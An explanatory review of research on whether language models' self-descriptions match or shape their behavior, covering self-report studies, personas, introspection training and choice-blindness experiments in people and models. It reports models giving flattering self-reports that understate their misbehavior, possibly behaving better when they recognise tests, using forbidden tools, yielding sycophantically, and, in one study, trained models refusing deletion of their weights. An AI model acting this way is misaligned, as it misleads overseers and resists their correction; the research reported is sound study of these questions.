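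Models might also do no better on themselves simply because they all behave alike. They nearly did on one set, which measured how often they answered knowledge questions correctly. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation on that set was specific to a model, compared with about 97% on the airline's rules. An accurate self-description could therefore capture much more on the airline's rules, but the models' answers about themselves still reached only +0.11. This comparison is rough because it covers just seven conditions and the models saw only the start of a long exchange.

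### "I would not" as a forecast and as a policy

The clearest effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that their answers were more flattering. On the six sets where a high rate means misbehavior, models given only a description put their own rate 15 points lower than that of agents in general. Across all nine sets, their self-reports averaged 19 points below the measured rates. In one set, which tests whether an agent under pressure will use a forbidden tool, every model predicted a rate of essentially zero for itself. Models also rated their own accuracy on knowledge questions higher than that of agents in general, so the effect wasn't a general preference for low numbers.

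In the answers that changed most, Blandfort and Pawar found that models asked about "you" often stated a policy ("I would not") and put the rate at exactly zero. When asked about a typical assistant, they estimated how often assistants give in. The researchers wanted a record of behavior, like the detective's in Anscombe's example, but the models often gave something closer to her shopping list, which sets out what to do. "I would not" may therefore be a reasonable statement of what the model should do, but it is a poor forecast of what it will do.

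Models predicted their own behavior better when they had evidence of what they had done. When they saw their measured rates in other conditions, the correlation between their predictions and their behavior rose from +0.04 to +0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 when it read the same records in the role of an outside analyst. In another test, six models each read their own record and those of the other five, and they predicted the others as well as themselves. The useful information was in the record, and any capable reader could extract it. An agent that writes its self-description from a log of its actions may therefore be accurate, but one that answers a question about its character without such a log probably relies on the general picture.

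The three strongest models in the study were no better at describing themselves than the smaller ones, although the data don't rule out a small advantage. Some of them almost never misbehaved in the agent tests, perhaps because they recognized that they were being tested.

### Questionnaires about character

Character files describe traits as well as rules, and models' reports of their traits are no more reliable than their statements about their policies. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of language models, such as adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the models' responses to ordinary requests.

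The models gave very stable answers about themselves, but these had little relation to how people rated their responses, so an agent's consistent account of its character may still be wrong. Across five traits, the average correlation was 0.09. The ratings were informative, since people and a panel of three language models agreed at 0.51. The correlation for wordiness was higher, at 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. For guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses), the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

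Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, compared 24 models' ratings of their own altruism with their choices in 17 short scenarios. The average self-rating was 77.5% of the way up the scale, and the models chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time. By this measure, three quarters of the models overestimated themselves by more than 5 points. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model that agrees fairly strongly with statements about kindness isn't predicting that it will make 77.5% of its choices altruistically. The scenarios also asked the model to advise a friend, and a model could recommend the less altruistic option without being selfish, for example by telling the friend to wait for help rather than swim out to a drowning stranger. The correlation between self-ratings and choices, which doesn't require the two scales to match, was 0.36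 and not statistically significant.

The gap between what models say they value and what they choose depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models stated in general terms with their choices in specific situations. The two agreed much better when models could give neutral answers to the general questions, but the correlation fell to around zero or below when models could make neutral choices in the situations.

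Software can also misread what a model states. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) describes agents that announced a decision and then acted. When software looked for the decision in ordinary prose, it found a mismatch with the action in 22.0% of cases for one model and 26.4% for another. When the agents had to mark the decision with a tag, the figures fell to 1.8% and 0.7%, so the agents almost always did what they had announced. Stating the next action is easier than describing a general habit, though, and the announcement was already in the model's input when it acted.

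### Training models to predict themselves

Models can learn to predict their own behavior, within limits. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict features of their own responses and took the results as evidence that models have access to facts about themselves that others lack. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) counters that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model only because the two were trained differently. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a way to make models report habits they learned in training, but leaves open whether such reporting is introspection in the strict sense.

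Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training from *Looking Inward* with four models. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting features of its next response, such as the second word, rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. Its descriptions of how it behaves across situations hardly improved, with their correlation with its actual behavior rising from +0.18 to +0.19.

They also trained models on their own past rates to predict how far the phrasing of a question pulls them toward answering "yes". On new topics, the correlation between Llama's predictions and its conduct rose from 0.46 to 0.93. The improvement didn't carry over consistently to the main tests, and where it did, self-knowledge explained only part of it. On a test of demographic bias, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22, but predictions of its conduct based on other models' conduct also improved by 0.13. Llama had become more like other models,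 which made it easier to predict without any self-knowledge.

Training on self-descriptions also changed the conduct they described. Llama's new predictions fit its new conduct (0.93) better than its old conduct (0.74). Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions fit its old conduct better (0.95, against 0.85 for its new conduct), so its self-description was already partly out of date when training ended.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found one way to keep the two together. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether its answer would change if a certain part of the input were removed, such as a hint from the user. The correct replies came from removing that part and seeing what the untrained model did. During training, the researchers penalized both wrong explanations and changes in behavior:

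loss = error in explanations + λ × change in behavior

The number λ sets the weight of the second penalty. The model's behavior still shifted a little, so in some cases the correct explanation of its new conduct differed from that of its old conduct. In these cases, the model's explanation matched the new conduct 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals, even though all its training examples described the old conduct. When λ was zero, its explanations fit the old conduct better.

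Guo and colleagues then copied parts of the model's internal activity from one question with a hint to another. The resulting changes in the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the second penalty. This is direct evidence that the same internal processing affects both what the model does and what it reports.

Their training question is also about how the presence of one piece of text affects a model's behavior. If a model could answer it reliably about its stored notes, a user could find out which notes affect its behavior without running hundreds of tasks. However, the training covered hints, the framing of a story and descriptions of the user's role. The gains in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments were narrow, which is a reason to doubt that the training would also work for notes.

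### False descriptions that could still work

An inaccurate self-description may still change an agent's behavior if the agent reads it. The accuracy studies measured only how models behave without the statement in their context, so they can't show what effect reading it would have. For example, DeepSeek falsely claimed that it always refuses to help with religious persuasion, but it might start refusing if a developer put the same sentence in its instructions.

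McMillan's comment rule makes it plausible that a self-description could change an agent's behavior even if it was false when written. Claude never wrote the comment unprompted, so "I mark every function with // @tracked" would have been false as a description, yet the rule made Claude Sonnet 4.6 write it in most functions. That rule was a command, and a self-description might work less well, but not because it was false beforehand.

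A false description can change an agent's behavior more than a true one, because an agent that already does what the text claims can hardly do it more often. A developer who deletes every line of a character file that doesn't match the agent's unprompted behavior might therefore remove the lines that affect its behavior most.

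## Does reading its own self-description change an agent's choices?

A model's statements about itself can change what it does when they are in its input, but the change often doesn't bring its behavior closer to what the statements describe. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models with and without those statements in their input.

### Stated intentions, visible or removed

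Each model filled in a questionnaire about how it intended to act in a task and then did the task. In some runs, both took place in one conversation, so the model's answers were still in its input when it acted. In others, the task began a new conversation. Each task had two questionnaires, which described different ways of acting. The model rated each questionnaire's statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers wrote the statements, so the model supplied only the ratings. The model had no instruction to act on its ratings.

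In the sycophancy task, the model answered 52 moral dilemmas. After each answer, it saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. The researchers counted how often it switched. One questionnaire was about judging independently, and the other was about deferring when uncertain. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then reviewed each answer and stated its confidence again. The other tasks were a card game where turning over more cards could win more but risked a penalty, and a test of whether the model pairs social groups with stereotyped words.

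The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) and sampling settings, with both questionnaires. They then calculated how closely the ratings tracked the behavior:

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 |
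| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

If one disposition shaped both the ratings and the behavior, the correlations should be similar in both columns, because the disposition would act whether or not the model could see its ratings. For sycophancy, the correlation vanished when the model could not see the questionnaire. The models' ratings correlated fairly well between the two kinds of conversation (+0.59), but their rates of switching did not (−0.02). This change in behavior suggests that the text in the conversation was influencing the model.

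For honesty, most of the correlation between self-ratings and behavior remained when the two were measured in separate conversations. The model couldn't have been following ratings it couldn't see, so a common cause is the better explanation. But the average correlation of +0.53 depends on three models with correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven others were at 0.15 or below. The paired conversations also shared a system prompt, which could have influenced both the ratings and the behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues treat honesty as a provisional case of a common cause.

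The text barely affected the stereotype test's results, which correlated at +0.98 between the two kinds of conversation. The negative correlation in the table doesn't show that stating a good intention makes a model more biased, because a model that endorses unbiased sorting and gives the same stereotyped pairings in both kinds of conversation would produce a similar correlation.

### A question can work like an instruction

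The rates of switching in the sycophancy task show the text's influence more directly than the correlations do. The researchers also ran the task after the Big Five, a standard personality questionnaire about broad traits such as openness and agreeableness:

| What came before the dilemmas in the conversation | How often models switched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
| Big Five questionnaire | 17% |
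| Questions about judging independently | 0% |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain | 43% |

The questions about judging independently lowered switching by 55 points compared with no questionnaire, which is a presence effect. The Big Five questionnaire comes closest to a placebo text because it doesn't mention the task, and it lowered switching by 38 points. The remaining 17 points are a rough estimate of the content effect, because the Big Five questionnaire also asks about agreeableness, which is relevant to whether to give in to others.

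Even the questions about deferring lowered switching by 12 points compared with asking nothing. Perhaps answering any questions about itself makes a model hold on to its first answers. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that such questions bring traits and values into the conversation, which the model's later answers then reflect.

The model's self-rating may not have caused these effects. The researchers caution that asking a model to evaluate a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it. A compliant model may also endorse whatever policy the question presents. The question would then cause both the rating and the behavior, without the rating affecting the behavior.

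The sycophancy data fit that account. Most of the +0.47 correlation comes from the difference between the two questionnaires. When the researchers compared a model's responses to the two under identical settings, the gap in stated intention was almost uncorrelated with the gap in switching (−0.02). In the card game the two gaps were correlated (+0.46), so the ratings there may carry some information beyond the wording of the questions.

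An experimenter could separate the effect of the question from the effect of the model's answer by editing only the ratings. If a model rated its intention to judge independently at 6, the experimenter would change the 6 to a 2, leave the question unchanged and see whether the model switched more often. Without that condition, the experiment shows that a conversation about a policy changes behavior, but not that the model's own statement does.

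Models were already cautious in the card game, so questions about avoiding losses had little effect. On average, models turned over 8.9 cards with no questionnaire, 8.1 after those questions, and 18.9 after questions about seeking gains.

### Personas that steady the answers but not the behavior

A character file usually describes who the agent is but not what it intends to do in a given task. Kocielnik and colleagues tested something similar by adding to the system prompt one of 30 short character descriptions, such as a former Olympic discus thrower or a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The descriptions came from a public collection of synthetic characters and weren't written by the models being tested.

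The personas made the models' self-reports more consistent, raising the correlation between a model's stated intentions in one conversation and in another from +0.53 to +0.67. But the intentions still didn't predict what the model did in a separate conversation. The correlation between intentions and behavior only moved from −0.07 to +0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty. None of the models that had lacked a positive link between statements and behavior gained one.

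This is a limited test of whether personas influence behavior, because being a discus thrower doesn't imply that a model should stand by its moral judgments. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) had earlier run a more direct test in *The Personality Illusion*. They prompted 12 models toward an agreeable persona, which in people would go with more conformity. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable (regression coefficient 3.95), but the change in their sycophancy was indistinguishable from zero (0.03, p = 0.67).

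That study mainly found that personality questionnaires poorly predict what models do. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a behavior were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Han and colleagues concluded that what models say about themselves is disconnected from how they act.

The 2026 study, by many of the same researchers, narrows that conclusion. The earlier work asked about broad traits, which only weakly predict specific acts even in people, and always gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations. When models were asked about a specific behavior in the same conversation as the task, their answers did predict it. Their answers to a Big Five questionnaire still didn't, with correlations of at most +0.07 for sycophancy, honesty and the card game. Yet filling in that questionnaire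 cut switching from 55% to 17%. A text that includes a model's self-description can therefore change the model's behavior even when the description doesn't predict it.

### A model's self-description in another model's prompt

Questionnaire ratings are a limited form of self-description. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models from nine laboratories write full first-person descriptions of their values, preferences and ways of deciding. (A quine is a program that prints its own code.) The researchers then gave each description to other models and to fresh copies of the model that wrote it, in place of the standard system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant." If a description specified the writer's preferences well enough, any model given it should make the same choices as the model that wrote it.

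The model chose between two options on each of 110 questions. One asks whether it prefers a memorable rounded figure or the exact figure with its decimals for a headline. Others concern moral priorities, AI governance and the model itself. Each run normally included every question four times, twice with the options reversed, and the model replied with a single letter.

The fidelity score compares two sets of answers:

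F = 1 − (1/N) Σ JSD(p_i, q_i)

N is the number of questions, p_i is how often the author chose the first option on question i, and q_i is how often the reader of the text did. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H measures uncertainty, from 0 when a model always gives the same answer to 1 when it chooses each option half the time. If the author always picks the first option and the reader always picks the second, that question contributes 0 to the score. If the reader instead picks the first option half the time, the divergence is 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31, and the question contributes 0.69.

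Fidelity is not a percentage of matching answers, and most of its range goes unused. Two different models score about 0.89 against each other under the standard prompt, and a model that answers all the questions again under that prompt scores 0.979 on average against its own earlier answers. The useful measure is therefore the gain, which is the reader's fidelity with the description minus its fidelity with the standard prompt.

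In one pair of models, GLM-4.5-Air scored 0.886 for similarity to DeepSeek-V3's answers before reading anything. With DeepSeek-V3's 500-word self-description in its prompt, it scored 0.831, a change of −0.055 (95% interval −0.099 to −0.015). The description made its answers less like DeepSeek-V3's. A fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.985 with only the standard prompt and 0.929 with the description. The copy scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air because it was the same model as the original, but the description also made its answers less similar to the original's.

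Across 20 such pairings of author and reader, the average gain from a 500-word description was −0.018. Ten pairs got significantly worse and one got better. The researchers tried descriptions of 100 to 2,000 words, told authors that another system would run the text, had a different model reword it, and told readers to answer exactly as the described entity would. None of these changes produced an average gain, and the data rule out a gain of 0.01 or more for these models and texts. Five rounds of rewriting by a model that could see the reader's mistakes didn't help either.

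### Movement in the wrong direction

Reading a description changed a reader's probability of choosing an option by 0.119 per question on average, compared with 0.094 for unrelated prose of the same length and 0.044 between two runs with the standard prompt. But in 15 of the 20 pairs, the reader's choices ended up further from the author's than they had been before.

Babu and colleagues found that much of this movement depended on which model was reading, regardless of which model had written the description. When one model read descriptions by different authors, the resulting changes in its answers correlated at +0.53. Reading the author's own description instead of a third model's brought a reader only 0.006 closer to the author. The descriptions therefore contained very little specific to their authors, as one would expect if models mostly repeat a general picture of AI assistants when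 asked about themselves.

Other texts did bring readers' answers closer to the author's, so text in a prompt can change a model's choices. Readers came closest when they had a list of the author's answers to the 110 test questions, averaging between 0.955 and 0.960 in three separate groups of models. That is almost as high as the author scored when repeating the test. Because the list is an answer key, this result shows only that models will follow specific text about the choice in front of them.

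A list of the author's answers to other questions didn't help. It seemed to do harm in the first version of the test, but this was an effect of the list's format, not its content. The list always put the chosen option first, and readers picked up the pattern, choosing the first option 63% of the time, up from about half. With the order randomized and better questions as examples, a list of 50 to 57 choices gave a gain of −0.008, a difference from zero that chance could explain.

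Descriptions that authors wrote from their own recorded choices didn't solve the problem either. They gave other models a gain of −0.031, again close enough to zero to be due to chance. They might have been expected to work better than descriptions written from introspection, because records of past conduct help models predict what they will do. When fresh copies of the author read record-based descriptions, it made almost no difference whether the author or another model had written them (0.852 against 0.846).

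### Descriptions written under an assigned policy

Self-descriptions did carry preferences to other models when the model writing them had an explicit policy in its prompt. The researchers wrote three policies of about 150 words each. One favors caution, human oversight and the familiar, another favors autonomy, discovery and broad moral concern, and the third favors whatever produces the greatest total welfare. Three models answered the questions with each policy in their prompts, then described themselves in up to about 500 words with the policy still present.

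When other models read these descriptions, their answers moved toward the author's answers under the policy, with an average gain of +0.185. Reading the policy text itself gave +0.198, so the author's paraphrase lost little. The same readers gained nothing from the ordinary self-descriptions on the same questions (−0.010). Fresh copies of the authors also returned to the policy's answers after reading the assigned descriptions.

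This is good evidence that the content of the descriptions affected readers' choices. The cautious and adventurous policies recommend opposite choices on many questions, and each description moved readers toward the choices of the policy it described. A general response to reading about an AI system couldn't move readers in both directions.

However, the size of the gain exaggerates the contrast with ordinary descriptions. Readers started much closer to the ordinary profiles (about 0.86) than to the assigned ones (about 0.68). A perfect description of an ordinary profile could have raised that 0.86 by only about 0.12 before reaching the level of a model repeating its own answers, though the ordinary descriptions didn't raise it at all.

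Babu and colleagues don't claim to know why the descriptions of ordinary preferences failed. The most obvious difference is that an author with an assigned policy could restate the policy it had been given, while an author describing its ordinary preferences had to work out what they were. It may have described them wrongly, or correctly but too generally to show whether it prefers rounded or exact figures. An agent's character file could have either fault.

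### When the author reads its own description

Even the author's choices changed when it read what it had written about itself. The following scores compare each model with its usual answers, averaged over all ten models:

| What the model had in place of the standard prompt | Fidelity to its usual answers |
|---|---|
| The standard prompt again | 0.979 |
| No system prompt | 0.960 |
| Prose about ocean currents | 0.954 |
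| Prose about everyday scenes | 0.943 |
| Another model's self-description | 0.926 |
| Its own self-description | 0.918 |

The fall from 0.979 to 0.918 is about 70% as large as the average difference between two models under the standard prompt. Part of the fall comes from removing the standard prompt, since fidelity drops to 0.960 when nothing replaces it. Compared with the two kinds of unrelated prose, which serve as placebos, a model's own description lowered fidelity by a further 0.036 and 0.025. The first difference is statistically significant, but the second could be chance. Grok 4.3 also contributes a lot to the average fall. Its fidelity fell to 0.843 with its own description but only to 0.968 with the prose about ocean currents. Without Grok 4.3, the average for the models' own descriptions would be 0.927.

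Reading another model's description affected a model nearly as much as reading its own, so the text didn't work by reminding the model of its particular preferences. The first-person voice and directives in such descriptions may matter more, and the placebo, which was prose about ocean currents, had neither. A better placebo would be a first-person text with directives about something unrelated to the questions.

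Fidelity measures how close the model's choices are to the author's usual ones. If the description misstates those usual choices, a model that follows it will move away from them, so a fall in fidelity doesn't show that the model failed to follow its description. Measuring compliance would require reading each description, writing down the answers it implies and checking whether the model gave them.

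The descriptions by Gemma 4 31B come closest to such a check. When the researchers told the model that its text would run another system, it wrote descriptions that included an instruction to say it has no preferences. With the 500-word version in its prompt, the model gave a usable answer in 163 of 440 attempts (37%), compared with about 97% in the initial screening, and otherwise declined to choose. The description was therefore false about how the model normally responds when asked to choose, but became largely true once the model read it. Other models that read these descriptions also declined more often, though the increase was much smaller. The fidelity score leaves out unanswered questions, so it does not reflect this effect.

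Apart from that case, the results show that a self-description can change a model's choices without moving them toward the choices it is supposed to describe. If a user adds an agent's self-portrait to its character file and the agent acts differently, the user can't conclude that it now acts as the portrait says. However, the evidence comes from one-letter answers about preferences, and no agent in the study carried out a task. A sentence such as "I always run the tests before I report a task as done" may have a stronger and more predictable effect than a page about values, because it names a particular action, as Gemma's instruction did.

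Training on a self-description can have a more specific effect than reading one had on these models. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, the model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues, which another model wrote from the researchers' definitions. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no preferences, intentions or actions. Asked to approve a change that would end the thing it identified with, each version refused more often than the original model, by 8 to 52 percentage points on average. For example, versions trained to identify with their weights refused the deletion of those weights 45 points more often. Across this test and two measures of what the model would keep,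 72 of 75 comparisons went in the predicted direction. Resistance to ending the other things mostly fell, so the training hadn't just made the models more protective of themselves. The self-conceptions were in the weights and the input contained no description, so editing a file couldn't remove the effect. However, the choices were hypothetical, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once.

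## Can an explanation invented afterwards come to guide later choices?

An explanation invented after one choice can still affect later ones. Suppose an agent runs the tests on Monday because the user mentioned a failing one, then writes that it always runs them. On Tuesday it runs the tests for a user who hasn't mentioned them, and it would have skipped them without that sentence. The sentence is a cause of Tuesday's test run even though it gave a false explanation of Monday's.

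The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Shkolnikov cites, distinguished a reason that merely makes sense of an action from the reason for which someone acted, which must be one of the action's causes. Because the distinction applies to each action separately, the agent's sentence can merely make sense of Monday's test run and still be a reason the agent ran the tests on Tuesday.

To show that an invented explanation can guide later choices, an experimenter has to know that the explanation is false and then test whether it has that effect. Experiments with people have done both.

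### Mistaken reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *Telling More Than We Can Know*) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a store and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

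In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon". When the students later had to name a detergent, those who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, memorizing the words doubled the share of expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box.

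Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by naming a plausible cause rather than by observing the actual one. In an experiment that supports this, removing a description of a baby's messy crib from a passage in a novel made no measurable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Most students who had read the description believed that it had increased the impact, and those who hadn't read it predicted the same increase. An outsider could therefore have guessed most of what the first group reported about their own reactions. Blandfort and Pawar found much the same in language models, whose self-descriptions fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that wrote them.

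The evidence has some weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they acknowledge that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Some of the students' reasons may also have been correct, because if the word pairs raised the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave them would have done so anyway. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to what they thought the experimenters expected. The stockings experiment also ended after shoppers explained their choice, so it can't show whether the invented reason affected anyone's next purchase.

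### Swapped faces and altered opinions

Asking people to explain a choice they didn't make is a more reliable way to get a false explanation. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

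Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when cases they mentioned afterward are included. Independent raters found the explanations of swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real choices. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had. Others still fit the original face, as when a participant holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile, so some trace of the real choice had survived. The researchers call the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*.

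Many of the same researchers then tested whether the false belief affected later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013), 40 people chose between faces in the same way, with three swaps each, and then chose again from all the pairs with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93.3% of the pairs without an earlier swap, but in only 56.6% of those with one. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 43.8%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally rejected. That last figure may overstate the swap's effect, because people with a weak preference may be both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds.

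A second experiment tested whether people came to like a face simply because they had looked at it for longer. One group openly received either the chosen or the rejected photograph to look at for ten seconds. These participants kept to their first choice in 88.3% of pairs after looking at the chosen face and 78.3% after looking at the rejected one. In a group that experienced swaps, the corresponding figures were 83.3% and 61.6%. The false belief therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of extra viewing time. But the difference between 78.3% and 61.6% only just reached statistical significance, and viewing time may account for part of the change.

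Everyone who received a swapped photograph also had to explain the choice, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the invented reasons from that of believing the false record. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) separated the two effects in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. They asked people at a Swedish university to rate 12 political proposals on a tablet, including one for the state to take over elementary schools from local governments. The software then displayed four of their answers, after moving two of them to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out and confirmed the displayed answers, while the other half also explained them.

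Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and about a week later. Both groups' opinions had shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for them. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 gave the same result.

The researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, so being in the explanation group must have caused the larger shift. This is good evidence that inventing reasons strengthens the effect of a false record. However, people who give reasons also spend longer thinking about the proposal. A third group that spent the same time listing arguments on both sides would be a useful control. The study also measured opinions only as marks on a scale, and people may state a new opinion without acting on it.

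### Why people might adopt their own inventions

Johansson and colleagues think *self-perception theory* best explains the faces experiment. According to this theory, people learn what they like partly by observing what they do, as an outsider would. So someone who believes she chose a face takes this as evidence that she finds it attractive.

Fiery Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is Rational*, argues that adopting explanations invented afterwards is useful. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can carry information that nobody has put into words. When people work out which beliefs and desires would have made an action reasonable, they put that information into a form they can reason with later. Suppose a hiker follows local custom and never camps in a dry riverbed. When a friend asks why, she decides that riverbeds must be prone to sudden floods.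 That belief played no part in her choice, but it is true, and it will help her in a country without the custom.

Cushman's argument works only if the original action contains useful information. In the faces experiment, the supposed choice came from the experimenter's sleight of hand, so it contained no information about the participant's taste, yet it changed what the participant later preferred. Cushman could reply that such tricks are rare in ordinary life and that explaining choices afterwards can be useful overall even if it sometimes misleads. That reply is weaker for language models, because a model's action may come from a random draw among possible next words. Explaining why the agent preferred that action might then provide no useful information.

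In *The Self as Narrator* (collected in *Self to Self*, 2006), the philosopher J. David Velleman argues that people want what they do to make sense to them, so they tend to act in ways that fit the story they tell about themselves. Someone who announces that he is going to bed has a reason to go, because staying up would not fit what he said. On this view, a self-description can become true because the person acts to fit it, and an invented explanation can guide later choices as soon as the person accepts it.

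One objection is that behavior can change while people's accounts of themselves stay the same. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1967 experiment by Valins and Ray in which people who feared snakes listened to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The recording sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but not when they saw pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who heard the same sounds but didn't believe they were heartbeats. Yet their answers about how frightened they were showed no sign that they thought they had become braver. Nisbett and Wilson found this pattern in most of the comparable studies they reviewed. Velleman could answer that people needn't be able to report the self-understanding that matters, but this would make his view harder to test. An agent's written account is easier to study because an experimenter can edit it.

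### Models and their own earlier answers

A language model can often check a claim about what it chose, because its earlier reply is still in the input. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran a version of the choice-blindness experiment on 15 models. Each model compared two answers to a request, chose the better one and gave its reasons. The next message calmly referred to the other answer as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Models accepted it more often when their original preference was weak.

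In another condition, where the models had stated their choice but no reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its actual choice was still in the input. Six models continued to reject the claim almost every time. Wu concludes that some models compare the claim with what they wrote earlier, while others reread the two original answers.

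DeepSeek-R1's written reasons therefore made it much less likely to accept a false account of its choice. They would have had this effect whether or not they had produced the choice. Lanham and colleagues found a similar effect when they edited a model's reasoning before it answered, but here the reasons affected what the model wrote after it had chosen.

Wu also tested 50 people, who missed 91% of the swaps. The people couldn't look back at what they had chosen, so this doesn't show that models remember their choices better. A model that accepts the false claim may just be going along with the user. When the user named the right answer but pressed the model to abandon it, the median model among the 13 with usable results did so 91.4% of the time. Unlike the faces experiment, this one didn't test whether a model that had defended the wrong answer would prefer it in a new comparison.

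Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured a second choice. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, and then asked for a final answer. They showed Gemma either its first answer or "xx" in its place, and in some conditions also gave it advice that supposedly came from another model. In a further experiment, they told Gemma that the first answer had come from a different model.

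| Supposed source of the first answer | Changed when the answer was visible | Changed when the answer was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| A different model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Gemma was much less likely to change its answer when it could see that answer, but the same kind of answer had no such effect when it was labeled as another model's. The other model's answer should have had more influence, because it is a second opinion, while a reminder of Gemma's own answer adds no information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model is biased toward staying consistent with itself. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when they could see them.

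A false record of a choice is less likely to influence a model that can easily see that the choice was wrong. In an easier task, the model had to pick the even number out of two, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own first answer.

The answers in these tests came without reasons, so the results concern records of choices, not explanations. The results suggest that the stored note "I decided to use pnpm for this project" might influence an agent more than "The previous agent decided to use pnpm for this project." An experimenter could test this by changing only the note's supposed author.

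### A secret choice that no model had made

A record of a choice can also affect a model that never made the choice. Shkolnikov ran a version of the secret-number game with ten numbered options on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Every run was identical until the model had to reveal its choice, yet the answers were spread across all ten options. The models also changed their answers when the question was repeated.

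Shkolnikov then selected an option by random sampling and put it into the conversation. When asked again, the model preferred that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations also followed the selection. When the conversation had contained a secret choice and a reason for it from the start, the models recovered both, so they can report a past choice and its reason when the text records them.

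An answer such as "option 7" therefore does not report an earlier choice, but once it is in the conversation, it largely determines what the model will report next. This is a very simple case of a model's false account of the past affecting its later answers. It is a weak test of whether such an account guides new decisions, because the model only has to repeat an answer it can see.

### Wrong diagnoses that agents keep

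In the Reflexion system, an agent writes a short reflection after each failed attempt, explaining what went wrong, and reads its stored reflections on the next one. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo in ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 tasks, and its only feedback was whether it had succeeded.

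To find agents whose explanations had stopped changing, the researchers calculated a repetition rate for each task:

repetition rate = (later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections − 1)

In 16 of the 50 tasks that led to at least one reflection, at least half of the reflections after the first were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the object that the task was about. In the most extreme case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the correct task appeared in the input at the start of every attempt.

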